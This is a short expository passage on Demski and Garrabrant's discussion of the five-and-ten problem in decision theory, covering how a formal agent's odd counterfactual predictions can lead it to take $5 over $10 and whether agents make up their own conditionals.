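Demski and Garrabrant don't think this dissolves the problem, because intelligent agents do make decisions, and successful ones must be doing something that works. Suppose you know that you will take the ten, and someone asks what would happen if you took the five. You might say, "I'd have to be blind!" This prediction is strange and perhaps false, but it does no harm, because you would still expect to have only $5, so you take the ten. The formal agent, by contrast, is about to take the five, and its strange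 prediction is about the ten, so the prediction stops it from making the better choice. People rarely seem to get stuck in this way, and Demski and Garrabrant think we don't yet understand why.

Someone who thinks that agents make up their own conditionals can agree with all of this. An agent may be free to imagine any outcome of taking the $10, but if it imagines getting $0, it ends up with only $5.
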